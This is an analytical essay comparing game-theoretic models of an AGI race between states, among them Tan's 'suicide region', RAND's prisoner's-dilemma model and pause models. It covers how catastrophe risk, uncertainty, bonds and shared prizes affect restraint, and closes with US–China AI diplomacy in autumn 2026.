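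*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*).

The table uses a cost of 1, a 50% chance that the AGI is safe and no share for the follower.

| Harm to each state (*D*) | Leading beats following if the prize is above | Deployment is worth its risk if the prize is above | Width of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | 100 |

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 50 and *D* is 100, a leader expects to lose 26 and a follower 50. Each state would therefore rather deploy than follow, even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed.

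As Tan says, the gap widens as *D* increases, if its width is the upper threshold minus the lower one. Proposition 3 in the paper reverses the subtraction but still has the result increasing with *D*. This sign error doesn't affect the thresholds.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where *p* is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons and *D* is the harm from retaliation if it doesn't. A state that doesn't attack suffers no harm, whereas a state that doesn't build AI can still be harmed by a rival's runaway AI. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is above 12 when *D* is 10, and above 102 when *D* is 100, so harsher retaliation does deter a first strike.

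### What if the rival might wait too?

In Tan's comparison, the follower always faces a rival that has already deployed, while the nuclear state that holds its fire faces an enemy that also holds fire. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack arises because a state can't be sure its enemy will hold fire. Much of the difference between the two cases therefore comes from what Tan assumes about the other side in each.

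A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. If the follower gets no share of the prize, deploying is better than waiting when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the first state waits | Prize needed if *D* is 10 | Prize needed if *D* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
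| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 0% | 12 | 102 |

The catastrophe cancels out completely only in the top row. If *D* is 100, even a 10% chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12.

The rival's AGI also has to be as dangerous as the first state's. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. If two years of research give a 50% chance of safe deployment, four years give 75%. Suppose the rival is two years behind and will certainly deploy when it is ready. The first state then halves the chance of catastrophe by waiting. If *D* is 100, it should deploy only for a prize above 52. A rival that skipped safety research to catch up would undo this benefit.

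Tan accepts that *D* can matter again when states can monitor each other. A leader that can confirm its rival is years from deploying has time to work on safety. But monitoring could also lead a laggard to deploy an unsafe system in desperation if it sees that the leader is about to finish.

The cancellation is mathematically correct if a government is certain that its rival will deploy immediately and at the same risk. It does not show that governments must be certain of this, and their certainty may be partly self-fulfilling.

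### Prisoner's dilemma, coordination game or chicken?

People often call the AI race a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In the kind of *coordination game* that matters here, each side wants to wait if the other waits and race if the other races, but both would rather that neither raced. In *chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each wants to keep going if the other swerves but would rather swerve than crash.

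Tan's payoffs can produce all three. In the examples below, *D* is 10, and if both states rush, they are equally likely to lead. In the last row, rushing also makes both projects careless, so the chance of safe deployment falls from 50% to 20%.

| Game | Prize | Both wait | Deploy while the rival waits | Wait while the rival deploys | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 8 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
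| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 0 | 4 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Chicken | 20 | 0 | 4 | −5 | −6.5 |

The prize of 8 lies inside Tan's suicide region, which runs from 2 to 12 when *D* is 10. Throughout that region, a state would rather deploy than follow, but would prefer that neither side deployed. So in the same region where Tan expects states to race to disaster, they could both decide to wait if each trusted the other enough.

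The larger the catastrophe, the less states need to trust each other in order to wait. By the formula with *r*, a state offered a prize of 8 should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to deploy when *D* is 10, or less than 94% likely when *D* is 100. For surprise attacks, Chassang and Padró i Miquel used a stricter test that allows for small doubts about the other side. By that test, mutual waiting can last for prizes up to about 8.7 when *D* is 10 and about 68.7 when *D* is 100, a range that is smaller than the whole region but still grows with *D*.

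In a game of chicken, fear of a catastrophe may restrain one side but not both. Each side has reason to convince the other that it will never stop, for example by passing a law that commits it to building AGI. Schelling's advice on making threats believable would be dangerous here because both sides might follow it.

### When the published models allow restraint

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Exactly one of them will build AGI. Being first is worth *A* and being second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra risk. A country that doesn't accelerate has a chance *x*, below 50%, of beating one that does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

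(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a coordination game if *c* is larger than the left side.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that doesn't accelerate has a 30% chance of winning against one that does. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Since winning is worth 80 more than coming second, that increase is worth 16. If *c* is 10, both countries will accelerate. If *c* is 30, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other doesn't.

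As in Tan's model, *c* cancels out here once one country accelerates. Both countries then incur *c* whatever the second one does, so the second should accelerate too. Tan argues that the RAND model describes countries that have yet to start racing, and that his own describes a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but even in the middle of a race, both countries can still slow down before they deploy AGI.

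Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In the version where each country sticks to one strategy, the profits made before then matter too. In the example with *c* at 10, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 6 when AGI arrives. If there is a 10% chance of AGI each round, careful development has to earn about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone to offset this. At a 50% chance, it has to earn 6 more per round, so cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer.

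Careful development may well earn less, since customers often pay for the most capable model. If accelerating alone earned 1 more per round and the chance of AGI was 10%, *c* would have to be above 25 to prevent acceleration. Two countries could instead agree to develop carefully and to accelerate permanently if either cheats. This is deterrence by punishment, so it works only if they can detect cheating.

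Philip Root, also at RAND, is less hopeful about repeated play. His *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

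*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives the simplest condition. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins *W* at the other's expense or loses control, which costs each side *D*. Building alone is a bad bet if the chance of losing control is above

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the chance of losing control has to be above 50% before both sides can settle on waiting. That threshold falls to 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

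Apart from the cost of deployment, this threshold is the same as Tan's upper one. The two works reach opposite conclusions because Tan takes the rival's deployment as given, while the essay treats it as something an agreement could change.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that people worried about AI safety see building AGI and "firing" it as the same act. A country that waits can't retaliate once its rival has succeeded, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". He is right that retaliation would come too late, but the 50% figure applies only to someone who thinks doom would be no worse than victory would be good.

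A commenter on the essay pointed out that a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever, and some leaders might think this way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, objected on more practical grounds. He thought a treaty would be extremely unstable in a close race, because being months behind could mean being permanently left behind. His objection is about whether anyone could trust the treaty, which the essay agrees is the hard part.

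### Small leads and safe pauses

All of these examples treat the rivals as equals, which the United States and China may not be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead. A state can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The important quantity is *C*, the cost of losing control measured against a safe win worth 1. For two equal rivals, a mutual pause can last if

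*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Above a second, higher threshold, a state should pause even if its rival races.

| Situation of two equal rivals | A mutual pause can last if *C* is above | Each should pause whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
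| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the lower and upper thresholds, they are in a coordination game. Uncertainty favours restraint because a state that cuts corners can't be sure of winning.

When one state is ahead, it may have reason to pause while the other has reason to race. Suppose that *C* is 2 in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, and that the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same strategy. The leader should pause even if the laggard races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning safely. But the laggard should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". If *C* were 4, the laggard would pause too.

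The model makes pausing look better than it is. It assumes that two states that both pause keep their usual chances of winning, and that the winner's AI is certain to be safe. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades, and the AI built afterwards might still be unsafe. The 15% risk is also a rough figure based on surveys of researchers, whose estimates vary widely.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, citing polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onwards. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence shows that concern has grown, but it is much weaker on whether governments would give up an advantage because of that concern. The trend can also reverse. In January 2025,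 President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

### Whose fear counts?

A government acts on its own estimate of the risk, so when two governments' estimates differ, restraint depends on the less worried one. Suppose both think losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, so that the essay's threshold is 10%. One puts the chance of losing control at 20% and the other at 2%. The confident government should build regardless of what its rival does. Knowing this, the worried government should build too, although it would much prefer an agreement.

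Fear of a catastrophe can also speed up a race if a state trusts its own caution more than its rival's. Suppose the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, is 100, and a state thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 40% chance. The expected harm is 50 if the state deploys, plus the cost of 1, and 60 if it lets the rival deploy, so it should deploy even if the prize is worthless. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the people who most fear a catastrophe may race hardest.

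Tan finds this reasoning among the leaders of several AI companies, though they can't all be more careful than their competitors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for staying at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to its competitors. OpenAI's founders also hoped to keep AI out of worse hands.

The saviour's argument also depends on the rival being nearly certain to deploy. In the example, if the state thinks its rival is less than 85% likely to deploy, it can no longer justify deploying on safety grounds alone. If it thinks its rival is more careful than it is, with a 60% chance of deploying safely, *D* restrains it again, and it should deploy only for a prize above 22.

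Some people hope that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would frighten everyone into cooperating. Tan expects it to have little effect, because it would raise *D*, which cancels out, or increase the saviour premium. But an accident can also show that AGI is less likely to be safe than people thought. If *p* fell from 50% to 10%, the prize needed to justify racing would rise from 2 to 10 even in Tan's original model, because the winner would be less likely to enjoy it. A public accident might also convince each government that the other is frightened, making both more willing to wait.

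### Making the fear count

A loss that only the deployer bears does not cancel out. Tan proposes that whoever deploys AGI should first post a bond, forfeited if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the example with *D* at 10, a private loss of 20 if deployment fails would raise the racing threshold from 2 to 22, which is the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states combined. Tan admits that nobody could post enough money to cover human extinction, but smaller sums would still help. The threat of sabotage has a similar effect because it adds a loss that only the builder bears.

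American voters can also punish their own government for racing, but they can't vote out China's. In polls cited in the LessWrong essay, 63% of Americans said in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Pressure from voters might restrain an elected government even when it expects its rival to continue, though it would give the rival less reason to stop.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed 25% of the prize, the racing threshold would rise from 2 to 4. A 40% share would raise it to 10, and a share of about 45% would raise it to 22. But the winner would have to keep its promise after AGI had made it powerful enough to break it. A promise to share benefits earlier, while each side still needs the other, would be easier to believe.

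### Restraint in autumn 2026

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the announcements of September 2026 followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. That month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

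We can't tell from these calls which game the companies think they are playing. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, a company would be better off if a rule bound everyone, and might race until one did. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts writes that the companies are plainly racing, but that this doesn't prove going fast is good for them, even selfishly. A company would give better evidence of which game it thinks it is playing if it slowed down to its own disadvantage, or kept an agreement it could have broken unnoticed.

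The American government has been more reluctant. In September, Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. In Shenzhen in November, he opposed global rules and described AI as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. In all of these models, a leader who sees a huge prize and a manageable risk has little reason to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is ahead has the strongest reason to pause, but only if it thinks losing control would be bad enough.

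Xi has spoken more readily about safety. He appealed to Trump in Shenzhen and has also mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, as the LessWrong essay notes. These statements are weak evidence that China would stop, because a country that is behind gains by persuading the leading country to slow down, whatever it plans to do itself.

Bessent described the new dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. If the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models, their estimates of the danger may become more similar. Abraham and colleagues say cooperation requires both a shared assessment of the risks and a way to confirm that the rival is holding back. Exchanging methods would help more with the first condition than the second, because a government can share its testing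 methods without revealing every model it has tested.
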